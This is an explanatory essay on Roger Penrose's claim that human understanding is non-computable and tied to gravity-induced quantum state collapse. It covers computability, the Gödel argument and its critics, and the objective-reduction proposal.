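# Penrose's quantum mechanism for non-computational thought, and the objection that quantum randomness cannot supply it

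## Computable, random and non-computable: what the dispute is about

Roger Penrose is a British mathematical physicist known for his work on black holes and general relativity. In two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that human understanding does something no computer can do, and that the brain must therefore use a physical process no computer can reproduce. He looks for that process in quantum mechanics, at the point where a state that combines several alternatives becomes only one of them. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that the brain uses this process in microtubules, hollow protein tubes inside nerve cells. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* reports the conventional view that the proposal is "almost certainly wrong".

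Supporters of "strong AI" hold that running the right program is enough to produce a mind. The philosopher John Searle denies this, but accepts that a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does. Penrose (1990) rejects both views. He holds that no computer could properly simulate even the outward behaviour of a conscious person, because a physical law can be mathematically exact and still not be computable. Judging that claim requires knowing what "computable" means and how a non-computable process differs from a random one.

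### What no computer can do

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, a finite number of internal states and a fixed list of instructions. Each instruction specifies what the machine does for one combination of state and symbol, including what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* uses only two instructions. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1. On a blank tape it prints 010101 and continues the pattern forever.

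A Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure that anyone has defined. The Church–Turing thesis, which Penrose accepts, is that it can carry out every possible procedure of this kind. Something is computable if a Turing machine could produce it, however much time and tape it needed. Faster chips and parallel processors therefore do not make more things computable.

Turing also proved that some well-defined questions lie outside that set. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Suppose a program H always did this correctly. H could then be built into a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and runs H to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, going into an endless loop if H outputs "it stops" and stopping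 if H outputs "it runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H's output is about D itself, and D does the opposite of what H outputs. H is therefore wrong about D, so no program can solve the halting problem in every case.

Non-computability is a property of an infinite family of questions, such as whether each possible program halts. No single program can answer every question in that family correctly. Penrose warns against misreading this to mean that some particular program's behaviour is unknowable. Any one of the questions is computable, because its answer is either "yes" or "no" and a trivial program exists that prints the right one, even if nobody knows which it is.

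If a program stops, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it stop, but no amount of running can show that it never will. In logic, a Π1-sentence (read "pi-one") states that a particular computation never stops. Many famous theorems have this form. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. A program could search for whole numbers that violate the theorem and stop when it first finds some, and the theorem amounts to the statement that this program never stops. Mathematicians know that it never stops because they have proved the theorem. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem concerns the human ability to recognise truths of this kind.

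An oracle is an imagined addition to a Turing machine that correctly answers a question the machine cannot compute. It is useful for measuring how far something goes beyond a computer. In a reply to critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose describes it as one extra command, which does A if a given machine eventually halts on a given number and B if it does not. Nobody knows how to build an oracle, but by this standard a physical process that helps a computer past its limits has to give correct answers.

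### Unpredictable, undetermined, random, non-computable

In ordinary speech, these four words have similar meanings, and much of the confusion about Penrose comes from using them interchangeably. A small example of each shows how they differ.

A process can be **unpredictable** even though its law fixes every step. Take a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and at each step delete the first digit after the point and shift the rest up one place. An observer sees only the leading digit, which shows whether the number is in the lower or upper half of the range. If the observer has measured the starting number to ten binary digits, about one part in a thousand, the first ten forecasts will be right and the eleventh will be a guess. This process is chaotic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* describes a two-dimensional version, the baker's transformation,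 which stretches and restacks a square. A computer with a program for the starting digits would reproduce every step. Any disorder in the output was already in those digits, a point that Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008) make about chaotic motion in general in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*. Penrose therefore classes chaotic systems as non-computable only in practice, and he denies that the brain could use their apparent randomness to do anything non-computable.

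An event is **undetermined** if the laws and the complete present state of the world do not determine whether it happens. On the orthodox account of quantum mechanics, measuring the spin of a suitably prepared particle gives "up" or "down" with probability 0.5 each, and nothing about the particle beforehand determines which. The term describes the process that produces a result, not the result itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a tossed coin and a coin placed on the table can show the same face.

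**Random** describes a process that follows no rule beyond a probability, such as repeated tosses of a fair coin. A long record of such tosses will almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself. A sequence can look disorderly without being random. The sequence 011011100101110111… contains every block of digits as often as a fair coin would in the long run, but it is just the binary numbers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, written one after another, and a few lines of code will print it. An infinite sequence that is truly random is non-computable, because any program that produced it would be a short description of it. This is why a source of chance might seem to be what Penrose is looking for.

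A process can also be **non-computable** without involving any chance. Imagine a universe that consists of a clock and a lamp. Its law refers to polyominoes, shapes made of equal squares joined edge to edge, and to a numbered list of all finite sets of them. At tick *n* the lamp is on if copies of the shapes in set *n* can cover an infinite plane without gaps or overlaps, and off if they cannot. The law fixes every future state of the lamp, but no computer program can work them all out, because none can answer this tiling question for every set. *A proof of Ollinger's conjecture* (2024) showed that this is true even for sets of eight polyominoes. Penrose is fond of this sort of example. Prospect's *Fearful symmetry* (2013) reports a talk in which he used tiles to picture a universe whose rules are well defined but never allow anyone to foresee what comes next.

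The lamp and the coin both produce sequences that no program can print, but the lamp's sequence has a hidden structure that the coin's need not have. Suppose a traveller from the lamp universe reveals that exactly 612 of the first 1,000 sets fail to cover the plane. Any set that fails will already fail on some finite patch, so a computer can try all the sets on larger and larger patches until 612 have failed, and conclude that the other 388 succeed. A number only ten binary digits long is therefore enough to work out all thousand answers. If we know only that a coin fell heads 612 times in 1,000 tosses, we can work out almost nothing about which tosses they were. The difference arises because each entry in the lamp's record is the answer to a mathematical question, and coin tosses need not be answers to anything.

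Nobody could tell directly from a finite stretch of data which kind of universe produced it, since a computer can print any finite list. Penrose concedes that direct observation cannot establish non-computability, and compares it with determinism, which nobody ever observed in Newton's physics. Physicists tested Newton's theory in other ways, found that it worked, and accepted determinism along with it. Penrose expects them to accept a non-computable theory in the same way, though he acknowledges the disadvantage that nobody has discovered the theory yet.

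### One quantum system, with numbers

Quantum mechanics, as physicists use it, combines a computable rule with a probabilistic one. An electron's spin illustrates both. Measuring it along a chosen direction gives either up or down, but before the measurement the electron can be in a superposition, a state that combines both alternatives, each with its own weight. The Born rule squares the size of each weight to get a probability, so weights of 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down give probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64.

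A superposition is more than ignorance about a hidden fact, because its weights can be negative or complex numbers. If one state has equal positive weights and another has the same weights with one made negative, both give fifty-fifty odds for up and down, but they give opposite results when the experimenter measures the spin along another, suitably chosen direction.

While nothing measures the electron, its weights change smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation. Suppose the spin starts as definitely up, with weights 1 and 0, in a magnetic field that gradually turns it over. The weights might be 0.87 and 0.50 after three microseconds, 0.6 and 0.8 after about 5.3, 0.50 and 0.87 after six, and 0 and 1 after nine. The change involves no chance, and a computer can calculate the weights at any moment to as many decimal places as anyone wants.

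If someone measures the spin at 5.3 microseconds, the result is either up or down, and the weights become 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. This jump is the collapse of the quantum state, which Penrose calls state reduction, or R. He calls the smooth evolution U. Of a thousand electrons prepared in the same way, about 360 will turn out up and 640 down, but nothing in the theory determines which ones. Penrose observes that even a perfectly precise simulation of the Schrödinger equation would not predict the actual outcome.

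Physicists disagree about what collapse is. In the many-worlds interpretation, it never happens and all the outcomes coexist. Some physicists regard it as a change in the observer's knowledge, and others as an appearance that arises when a system interacts with its surroundings. Penrose thinks it is a real physical event that does not require an observer.

Two electrons can share a state with weight 0.6 for "both up" and 0.8 for "both down". Neither electron then has a spin state of its own, and if a measurement finds the first one down, a measurement of the second along the same direction will also find it down, however far away it is. This connection, called entanglement, makes simulation harder because every combination of alternatives needs its own weight. Two electrons need four weights, and fifty need about a million billion, but the calculation is still computable. Quantum computers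 use superposition and entanglement to do certain tasks faster, but, as Penrose himself notes, they perform no non-computable operations. Anything non-computable in quantum physics would therefore have to enter with the collapse.

### Penrose's steps, and the objection

Penrose's case is a chain of five claims:

1. Human understanding, most clearly in mathematics, is not a computation.
2. The brain is a physical object and obeys the same laws as everything else.
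3. Some physical law must therefore be non-computable.
4. The only gap in known physics where such a law could matter to a brain is the collapse of quantum states.
5. Microtubules protect quantum states for long enough to let the brain make use of that law.

The links are not equally strong, and Penrose does not present them as equally strong. The first rests on his argument from Gödel's theorem. The fourth is an argument by elimination. The smooth equations of classical and quantum physics appear to be computable, so he looks for non-computability where they stop applying. He acknowledges a possible exception. The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found that an ordinary wave equation can lead from computable starting data to a non-computable result, but Penrose doubts that this matters physically, since it happens only with data that are not smooth. The fifth link is the easiest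 to replace. In 1990 he was looking instead at the growth and shrinkage of the tiny spines through which neurons connect, and he wrote that his arguments did not depend critically on that suggestion.

Penrose proposes that, in a suitably organised brain, the purely probabilistic collapse of standard quantum theory gives way to "some subtle non-computational decision" about which alternative becomes real. Collapse would then be non-computable, like the lamp described above, rather than random, like the coin. Critics often misread him as saying that quantum chance frees the mind from computation. When the philosopher Tim Maudlin attributed to him a theory in which collapses happen by chance and the non-computable element lies in their exact timing, Penrose replied that he had said neither thing and that what mattered was which of the superposed states emerged.

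A fair objection must therefore address Penrose's proposal that collapse follows a non-computable law rather than chance. The objection is that known quantum physics supplies only chance at the moment of collapse, that chance does not give a computer the power Penrose is looking for, and that no experiment, including the tests of entanglement known as Bell-inequality experiments, has shown collapse following his proposed law.

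## Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, and what it asks physics to supply

Penrose looks beyond known physics because of an argument from mathematical logic. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor disprovable. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that the mind therefore cannot be a machine, and Penrose has defended his own version of the argument since 1989. In his 1996 reply to critics, Penrose recalled learning the theorem from a Cambridge lecture course in 1952–53, when his views were close to strong AI. He had worried that Gödel had found truths forever closed to human reason, but he left the course thinking that people can go beyond any fixed set of rules they can trust.

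### From trusting a procedure to trusting something more

In his 2012 foreword, Penrose states the argument for Π1-sentences, which say that a particular computation never stops. Let A be a procedure for establishing such sentences. Given a program and an input, A stops and prints "yes" if it has established that the program would run for ever on that input. Otherwise A may itself run for ever. A is *sound* if it never prints "yes" wrongly. The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, gives the exact theorem, which has a short proof:

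1. Number all programs, and write C<sub>q</sub>(n) for what program q does when its input is the number n.
2. Use A only on cases where the program's number and the input are the same, to find out whether C<sub>n</sub>(n) runs for ever. This is itself a computation on n, so it is somewhere in the list. Call it program k. Then C<sub>k</sub>(n) stops exactly when A prints "yes" about C<sub>n</sub>(n).
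3. Let n be k. Now C<sub>k</sub>(k) stops exactly when A prints "yes" about C<sub>k</sub>(k), which would mean that C<sub>k</sub>(k) never stops.
4. If A is sound, C<sub>k</sub>(k) therefore cannot stop, and A never prints "yes" about it.

The sentence "C<sub>k</sub>(k) never stops" is called G. It is true, and A cannot establish it.

A simple version of A shows how this works. Suppose A reads a program's text and prints "yes" if the text contains no stop instruction. A program without a stop instruction can never stop, so A is sound. Program k also reads a program's text, but it stops if it finds no stop instruction and otherwise loops forever. Because k's own text contains a stop instruction, k loops forever when it reads itself. Anyone can work this out, but A never prints "yes" for k because it finds the stop instruction.

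Gödel's theorem is undisputed. Penrose adds that anyone who trusts A never to be wrong has just as good a reason to accept G, even though A cannot establish G. Adding G to A does not remove this limitation, because the enlarged procedure has a new G of its own. A programmer could automate adding such sentences, but the result would still be a single program with its own G.

The argument also applies to formal systems. A formal system F is a set of axioms and rules exact enough for a computer to check every proof. Standard examples are Peano arithmetic, which deals with the whole numbers, and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), in which mathematicians can express almost everything they do. Here G is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Feferman credits David Hilbert with noticing why any Π1-sentence proved in a consistent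 F must be true. Suppose F proved that some computation never stops when it does stop. The steps of that computation would give a second proof in F, that it stops, so F would be inconsistent.

In 1990, Penrose applied this to people by assuming that mathematicians judge truth by an algorithm and trying to show that this leads to absurdity. Different mathematicians might use different algorithms, but Penrose argued that a correct argument that convinces one will convince the others once they grasp it, so the algorithms must amount to one shared system. If mathematicians knew this system and trusted it, they could construct its G and see that G was true, which the system cannot do. The shared algorithm must therefore be so complicated or obscure that nobody can ever know it to be valid. Penrose finds this incredible because mathematicians break a proof down into simple and obvious steps and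 do not defer to rules they cannot understand. He calls this as blatant a reduction to absurdity as one can hope for, "short of an actual mathematical proof".

Gödel was more cautious than Penrose. In a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that are absolutely unsolvable. Penrose has to rule out the second possibility to reach his own conclusion.

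### Error, complication and ignorance

Penrose's 2012 foreword lists three objections to the step from the theorem to human minds.

One objection is that mathematicians make errors, so a theorem about sound procedures need not apply to them. Penrose replies that the errors are correctable, and that he is concerned with the ideal of correctness mathematicians aim at and their ability to perceive it. In 1996 he asked how people could recognise a non-computational ideal if they were merely computational. He also warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the sciences that depend on it would collapse too.

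The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995) was not persuaded by Penrose's argument, which he reviewed under the same title as Penrose's book, *Shadows of the mind*. Mathematicians retract their mistakes, so a program that simulated them would also have to be able to retract its earlier outputs. Such programs exist, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to them. Putnam also distinguished the program an actual mathematician's brain might run from the standards of ideal mathematics. He argued that if no program captures those standards, that is hardly a problem for physics. This challenges the link between Penrose's logic and his physics, because physics has to account for actual brains, which make mistakes.

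Another objection is that the algorithm behind human mathematics might be far too complicated for anyone to construct its Gödel sentence, G. Penrose answers that this does not matter because his argument is about what is possible in principle. Mathematicians accept Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes even though it involves multiplying numbers too large to write down in the observable universe.

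But a program can be short enough to write down and still too complicated to understand. Putnam imagines one that fills a volume the size of the New York telephone directory. Even if each rule that mathematicians knowingly use is obviously sound, the program might generate exactly those rules without anyone being able to tell that it does. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) makes a similar point in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. Penrose treats the program as a list of axioms and rules that people can inspect one at a time. Logicians can turn any theorem-producing program into such a list, but if the program simulates a whole brain, a single "rule" may be about as complicated as the brain.

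In his 1996 reply, Penrose focuses on the process that produced the algorithm rather than on the finished algorithm. He argues that even if nobody could understand an intelligent robot's program, its builders would know the learning methods they had used and could construct the corresponding formal system from them. This argument works less well for brains, because nobody built them. Even for robots, someone can know how a program was produced without knowing that it is never wrong.

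Penrose takes most seriously the objection that people do not know which algorithm they follow and so cannot construct its G. This was Gödel's own reservation, and Penrose does not claim that logic alone removes it. He argues that natural selection could not have produced such an algorithm, because it would have to handle mathematics far beyond anything that helped our remote ancestors survive. He thinks selection could more plausibly have favoured a general capacity for understanding, which people later applied to mathematics.

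Penrose's example is Goodstein's theorem, which states that every sequence of a certain kind eventually reaches 0, whatever number it starts from. In the sequence that starts from 4, one writes 4 in powers of 2, as 2², changes every 2 to a 3, which gives 3³ = 27, and subtracts 1 to get 26. One then writes 26 in powers of 3, changes every 3 to a 4, and subtracts 1 to get 41. The next numbers are 60 and 83. The number of steps it takes to reach 0 from 4 has more than 120 million digits. Mathematicians prove the theorem by matching the sequence with a sequence of infinite numbers that gets smaller at every step and therefore has to end. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that the theorem cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic.

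Goodstein's theorem shows that people can reason beyond Peano arithmetic, but not that they can reason beyond computers. The theorem is provable in ZF set theory, and a computer can search for proofs in ZF as easily as in Peano arithmetic.

The evolutionary argument has become more important to Penrose over time. In *Can computers become conscious?*, his prepared reply to Penrose at a 2016 symposium, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Penrose proposed setting Gödel's theorem aside and relying on evolution instead. Aaronson answered that claims that something "couldn't possibly have evolved" have a poor record in biology. He joked that if theorem-proving had needed its own survival value, we would expect only a few oddballs to be obsessed with it, as is the case.

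The argument from evolution also depends on the Gödel argument. Many people who think the mind is a computer would agree that evolution favoured general understanding over a special algorithm for mathematics, but they would add that general understanding is itself computational. In his 1996 reply, Penrose denies this on the grounds that a simple computational process would be open to the Gödel argument.

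### Can anyone see that mathematics is consistent?

Critics have concentrated on the claim that people can see the truth of G. Since G is equivalent to the consistency of F, Aaronson asks in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5* which systems people can supposedly see are consistent, and how someone who saw this could convince anyone else. In his 2016 talk, he said he was very confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent and that ZF seemed consistent too, but that he had no idea about ZF with one of the strongest known axioms of infinity added. He reaches such opinions by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a computer from doing the same.

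In a commentary printed with Penrose's 1990 summary, the logician George Boolos argued that people can see only that *if* ZF is consistent, then its G is true. He described a set theorist who received a manuscript claiming to prove that a theory he was fond of was inconsistent. The set theorist found the mistake on about page 39. He may well have expected to find one, but he did not know beforehand that it was there. Boolos compared present-day mathematicians with Gottlob Frege in May 1902, a month before Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that his system contained a contradiction. Perhaps in two hundred years, Boolos suggested, someone will find a million-page proof in ZF that 0 = 1.

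Knowing that G is true if F is consistent gives people no advantage over computers, because, as Feferman notes, Peano arithmetic itself proves this conditional. A computer that is allowed to assume the consistency of F can therefore derive G, as Aaronson points out, and people who assert G rely on the same assumption. *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, on the website Reducing Suffering, accuses Penrose of confusing a proof of G inside the system, which Gödel showed to be impossible, with becoming convinced of G by informal reasoning, which may be right or wrong and which Gödel's theorem does not address.

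Turing had already given a version of this answer in his paper on machine intelligence, where he considered the argument from Gödel and saw no reason to require a machine to be infallible when people are not. Penrose's main response is that proof is supposed to produce belief, so mathematicians who accept what a system proves are already committed to its being sound. That is a fair description of how they behave, but people can act on a commitment without knowing that it is correct. Frege, for example, was committed to a system that turned out to be inconsistent.

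Mathematicians can also gain confidence in a system without directly perceiving that it is consistent. Feferman describes work in which logicians show that one system is consistent if another, more trustworthy one is. All the mathematics used in science appears to fit into a system they can justify on the basis of Peano arithmetic. Feferman's criticism is instructive because he, too, thinks it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer. He found technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind* and judged that they did not by themselves undermine its argument, but he thought the argument did nothing to strengthen his own view.

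*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect F and find it sound. Chalmers, who thought most reviewers had missed it, restates it roughly as follows. Suppose that F captures every method of proof open to a certain mathematician. She trusts her methods, so she concludes that F is sound. She also concludes that F′, which is F plus the statement that F captures her methods, is sound. It follows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But she reached this conclusion using only what F′ contains, so F′ should also be able to prove it, and by Gödel's theorem it cannot. Therefore F does not capture her methods.

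Chalmers blames the contradiction on her trust in herself. Take any reasoner, computer or not, that is certain it never believes anything false. Let S be the sentence "this reasoner does not believe S". If the reasoner believed S, S would be false. Since the reasoner is certain that it believes nothing false, it concludes that it does not believe S. That is what S states, so the reasoner now believes S and has contradicted itself. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

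Penrose's answer is to restrict what the reasoner may assert. A reasoner that asserted a Π1-sentence exactly when it was true would be a kind of oracle, since no computer could do this. It could consistently believe that everything it asserts is true. S would then be about an oracle rather than an ordinary computation, so it would not be a Π1-sentence and the reasoner would never have to assert it. If the reasoner is a computer, the corresponding sentence is a Π1-sentence, and the contradiction still arises.

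Penrose shows that a reasoner can be certain of its own soundness without contradiction, provided it is not a computer. But he does not show that human mathematicians have this certainty. If they are sound without being certain of it, or only very reliable, they could still be computers.

### The lookup table

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) surveys fourteen objections to consciousness in digital computers. It classes the Gödel argument as one about which outputs a system can produce for given inputs, and as an argument that digital consciousness is strictly impossible rather than unlikely. But if the argument is about outputs, it is easy to imagine a computer that produces the right ones.

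Aaronson describes a table of what a person would say in reply to every question anyone could ask within, say, a million years. The table would be enormous but finite, and a computer could look up the answers, so some program reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. Maudlin (1995) raised a related objection in *Between The Motion And The Act*. As Penrose summarises it in his reply, everything a human being ever says or writes is finite, so some program could produce all of it.

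Penrose concedes in *Shadows of the Mind* that such a table could exist, but he denies that it would be a proper simulation, because it gives no reason to think that the mathematical statements in it are true. Whoever filled it in would have needed the understanding it was supposed to replace. He also objects to its size. A table covering every exchange of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, would need around 10<sup>301</sup> entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. In his reply to Maudlin, he adds that observations of the planets are also finite, so a long enough list could reproduce them all, but nobody takes that as a reason to doubt that the planets follow a law.

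Aaronson thinks this gives up the central claim, that no computer could even simulate a conscious person. If Penrose accepts that the table gives all the right answers but rejects it for lacking understanding, he has moved to Searle's position, that a computer could imitate a mind without having one. Penrose might instead mean that no program of reasonable size could simulate a conscious person. That would be a claim about efficiency, which Gödel's and Turing's theorems do not address. Nobody knows how to prove that no short program could simulate a particular person.

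The comparison with the planets helps Penrose in one respect, since a non-computable law can produce a finite record, as it does for the lamp. Lucas answers the finiteness objection similarly, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, by appealing to what a living person could still do rather than the complete record of what the person did. But astronomers had a law that predicted new observations, and Penrose has no such law for the brain. His case for extending the record in a non-computable way therefore still depends on the Gödel argument.

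### What computers have done since

In 1990 Penrose guessed that no computer of the present kind could properly pass the Turing test, "at least not in the foreseeable future". In the test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing had suggested that computers might fool an average interrogator 30 per cent of the time after five minutes, but Penrose wanted much longer questioning. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests using the language model GPT-4.5. When it was told to adopt a human persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and computers checked some of the proofs line by line.

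These proofs do not refute Penrose's claim in principle. A program that listed every possible proof in a formal system would eventually reach any theorem of that system, so nobody doubted that a computer could prove such theorems given unlimited time. Penrose's claim is about the system's G, which cannot be proved within the system. An AI system that moved to stronger axioms could prove that G, but the stronger system would have a new G that it could not prove.

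Progress in AI counts against weaker claims. In 1996 Penrose did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue", but language models now do. He also expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer without understanding. Five-minute tests are evidence against that expectation but don't settle the matter. Feferman believed that finding a proof takes a mixture of insight and inspiration that machines cannot share with people. Computers now find proofs that had escaped people, so discovering difficult mathematics does not require whatever is special about human insight.

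### More than a halting oracle

If Penrose's argument succeeded, it would demand a great deal from physics. Penrose says that an oracle for the halting problem in the brain would not be enough, and does not seem to be necessary either. Such an oracle is the obvious candidate because each application of the argument yields a Π1-sentence, and deciding Π1-sentences is equivalent to deciding the halting problem. It would not be enough because the four-step proof works just as well for computers equipped with one. There is a sentence about such machines that they cannot establish, but that anyone who trusted them could see is true.

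Sentences harder than Π1-sentences form an infinite hierarchy. A Π2-sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that…". Examples are Goodstein's theorem and the statement that a certain program stops on every input. Each further switch between "for every" and "there is" takes the sentence up a level, and an oracle for one level cannot answer every question at the next. Aaronson once asked Penrose why he did not also conjecture that the brain can solve problems that a halting oracle cannot, then problems that the next oracle up cannot, and so on. Penrose replied that he would conjecture that as well.

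But no human mathematician can answer every question even at the lowest level, so Penrose proposed a "cautious oracle" as a closer model of an idealised mathematician. Given a sentence from any level of the ladder, it answers "true", "false" or "cannot tell", or it continues for ever without answering. Its "true" and "false" answers are always right.

This description does not by itself imply non-computable power. A program that searches Peano arithmetic for a proof or a disproof of each sentence already fits it, assuming that what Peano arithmetic proves is true. Penrose needs an oracle that correctly answers more questions than any program could. For a collapsing quantum state to serve as this oracle, its outcomes must depend on which mathematical statements are true.

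Aaronson doubts that non-computational power would explain consciousness, since a halting oracle seems to him just as "robotic" as a Turing machine. Penrose connects the two through understanding, which he thinks requires awareness, but he does not claim to know what consciousness is.

Penrose's argument faces a further difficulty, because he accepts that the same reasoning applies to the cautious oracle too. If seeing a truth that a trusted device cannot establish proves that the mind is not that device, then the mind cannot be any exactly specified device. That would seem to rule out even a brain that follows an exact but non-computable law. Penrose describes what is needed as a never-ending ability to "stand back" and contemplate whatever one was considering before, and he admits that it is hard to imagine how to build this into a physical theory.

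## The proposed law: gravity collapses quantum states

Penrose also has a reason for changing quantum theory that doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem. He thinks the theory contradicts itself, and he proposes that gravity resolves the contradiction. His proposal, called objective reduction, is that a superposition of two different arrangements of mass collapses by itself after a calculable time, whether or not an observer is present. Physicists can test this without taking a view on consciousness.

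### Two rules that conflict

In quantum mechanics as physicists use it, smooth evolution (U) applies until somebody makes a measurement, and then collapse (R) applies. But a measuring device consists of the same kinds of particles as the thing it measures, so U should govern the device too, and U never turns a superposition into a single outcome. If an atom is in a superposition of having decayed and not having decayed, U puts a detector next to it into a superposition of having clicked and not having clicked. Erwin Schrödinger extended the example to a cat that the detector would kill if it clicked. U leaves the cat in a superposition of dead and alive. In his 2012 foreword, Penrose calls this conflict the elephant in the room, because "R blatantly violates U".

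Most physicists deny that there is a contradiction. Penrose (1992), in *Gravity and quantum mechanics*, sorts their replies using a remark the physicist Robert Wald made to him: "If you really believe in quantum mechanics, then you can't take it seriously." Niels Bohr believed in the theory and treated the quantum state as a tool for calculating probabilities, so in his view nothing physical jumps. Those who take the state to be real must accept either that U always holds or that something interrupts it.

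Hugh Everett kept U, and the result is the many-worlds interpretation. When Aaronson met Penrose, he was struck by how wholeheartedly Penrose agrees with Everett that the present theory implies many worlds. Penrose takes this as proof that the theory needs changing. In 1992 he objected less to the extravagance of many worlds than to what the idea leaves unexplained, including why the squares of the weights should be probabilities. He is also dissatisfied with decoherence, the loss of usable superposition when a system interacts with its surroundings. In *Consciousness in the universe* (2014), Hameroff and Penrose call it a pragmatic procedure that does not settle which part of the world counts as the surroundings or explain how an isolated system could collapse.

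Quantum theory is therefore inconsistent only for someone who believes the quantum state is real and rejects Everett's many-worlds interpretation.

### Why gravity?

One of Penrose's reasons for suspecting that gravity collapses quantum states concerns the direction of time. His 1992 lecture describes a hall with a photon source at one end, a detector at the other and a half-silvered mirror between them, tilted to reflect half of the light into a side wall. If the source emits a photon, the Born rule correctly gives a probability of one half that the detector receives it. If the detector receives a photon, applying the rule backwards also gives a probability of one half that the source emitted it, but the source almost certainly did. Otherwise, the photon would have had to come out of the opposite side wall and bounce off the mirror, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

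Penrose traces the second law to gravity, through the extremely smooth geometry of the Big Bang. He concludes that the physics behind the second law and the physics behind quantum probabilities are two aspects of one undiscovered theory. This conclusion does not follow from the example, because the backward odds depend on how often walls emit photons, which may be a fact about walls rather than about collapse.

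Penrose's main argument starts from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves spacetime. If a small lump of matter is in a superposition of two positions, it would curve spacetime differently in each, so the superposition contains two spacetimes. To treat them as parts of one state, a physicist has to know which point in one corresponds to which point in the other.

General relativity provides no such matching, and only an approximate one is possible. Penrose states that the theory's basic principle "forbids a meaningful precise labelling of individual points in a space-time", as quoted by the Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi in *On the conjectured gravity-related collapse rate E<sub>Δ</sub>/ħ of massive quantum superpositions* (2021). Diósi arrived at the same collapse time as Penrose by a different route.

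The two spacetimes lack a matching in time as well as in place. A lump at rest has a definite energy, and physicists call its state stationary because nothing observable about it changes. Its quantum weight, a complex number, turns like a clock hand at a rate proportional to the energy, and defining that rate requires a time variable. Each spacetime has its own direction of time along which nothing changes, but the two have no such direction in common. Penrose (1996), in *On Gravity's role in Quantum State Reduction*, concluded that the energy of the superposition is therefore slightly uncertain and that the superposition cannot last.

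### From a mismatch to a lifetime

Penrose has given several versions of the calculation. In *On the Gravitization of Quantum Mechanics 1*, from 2014, he bases it on the equivalence principle, according to which gravity vanishes locally for anyone in free fall. Howl, Penrose and Fuentes (2018), in *Exploring the unification of quantum theory and general relativity*, set it out in full. In outline it runs as follows:

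1. Pick a point near the lump. An object released there would fall with acceleration g<sub>1</sub> if the lump were on the left and g<sub>2</sub> if it were on the right.
2. By the equivalence principle, the proper description of a small quantum experiment at that point uses a freely falling frame of reference. The superposed lump supplies two such frames.
3. Descriptions in the two frames differ in how far the clock hand has turned. Part of the difference grows in proportion to time and is harmless. Another part grows as the cube of time, multiplied by (g<sub>1</sub> − g<sub>2</sub>)². In quantum field theory, a difference of this second kind means that the two descriptions do not even share the same empty space, so strictly nobody may add them together.
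4. Take (g<sub>1</sub> − g<sub>2</sub>)² as the size of the mismatch at that point and add it up over all of space. Dividing by 8πG, where G is Newton's gravitational constant, gives an energy:

E<sub>G</sub> = (1/8πG) ∫ |g<sub>1</sub> − g<sub>2</sub>|² dV

5. Treat E<sub>G</sub> as the uncertainty in the energy of the superposition. An unstable atomic nucleus with an energy uncertainty E lasts for a time of about ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. By analogy, the superposition lasts on average for

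τ ≈ ħ/E<sub>G</sub>

E<sub>G</sub> is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions, with one counted as positive and the other as negative. Penrose (2026) describes it more simply in *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality*. If two identical copies of the lump started in exactly the same place, E<sub>G</sub> would be the energy needed to pull one away to the second position, with gravity as the only force between them.

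The factor 8π is a convention. Howl and colleagues treat the numerical constant as a free parameter and choose the value that makes E<sub>G</sub> equal to this pulling-apart energy. Diósi and Antoine Tilloy had obtained the same value in 2017 from a more detailed model.

The last step is an analogy, not a deduction. Howl and colleagues acknowledge that quantum theory alone cannot yield the decay, and they assume a deeper theory that would. Diósi criticises the third step, arguing that the term that grows as the cube of time comes simply from the kinetic energy a body gains as it falls, and that the difference between the two versions of empty space is irrelevant to slow, light objects. He still thinks Penrose's reasoning may lead to the right conclusion.

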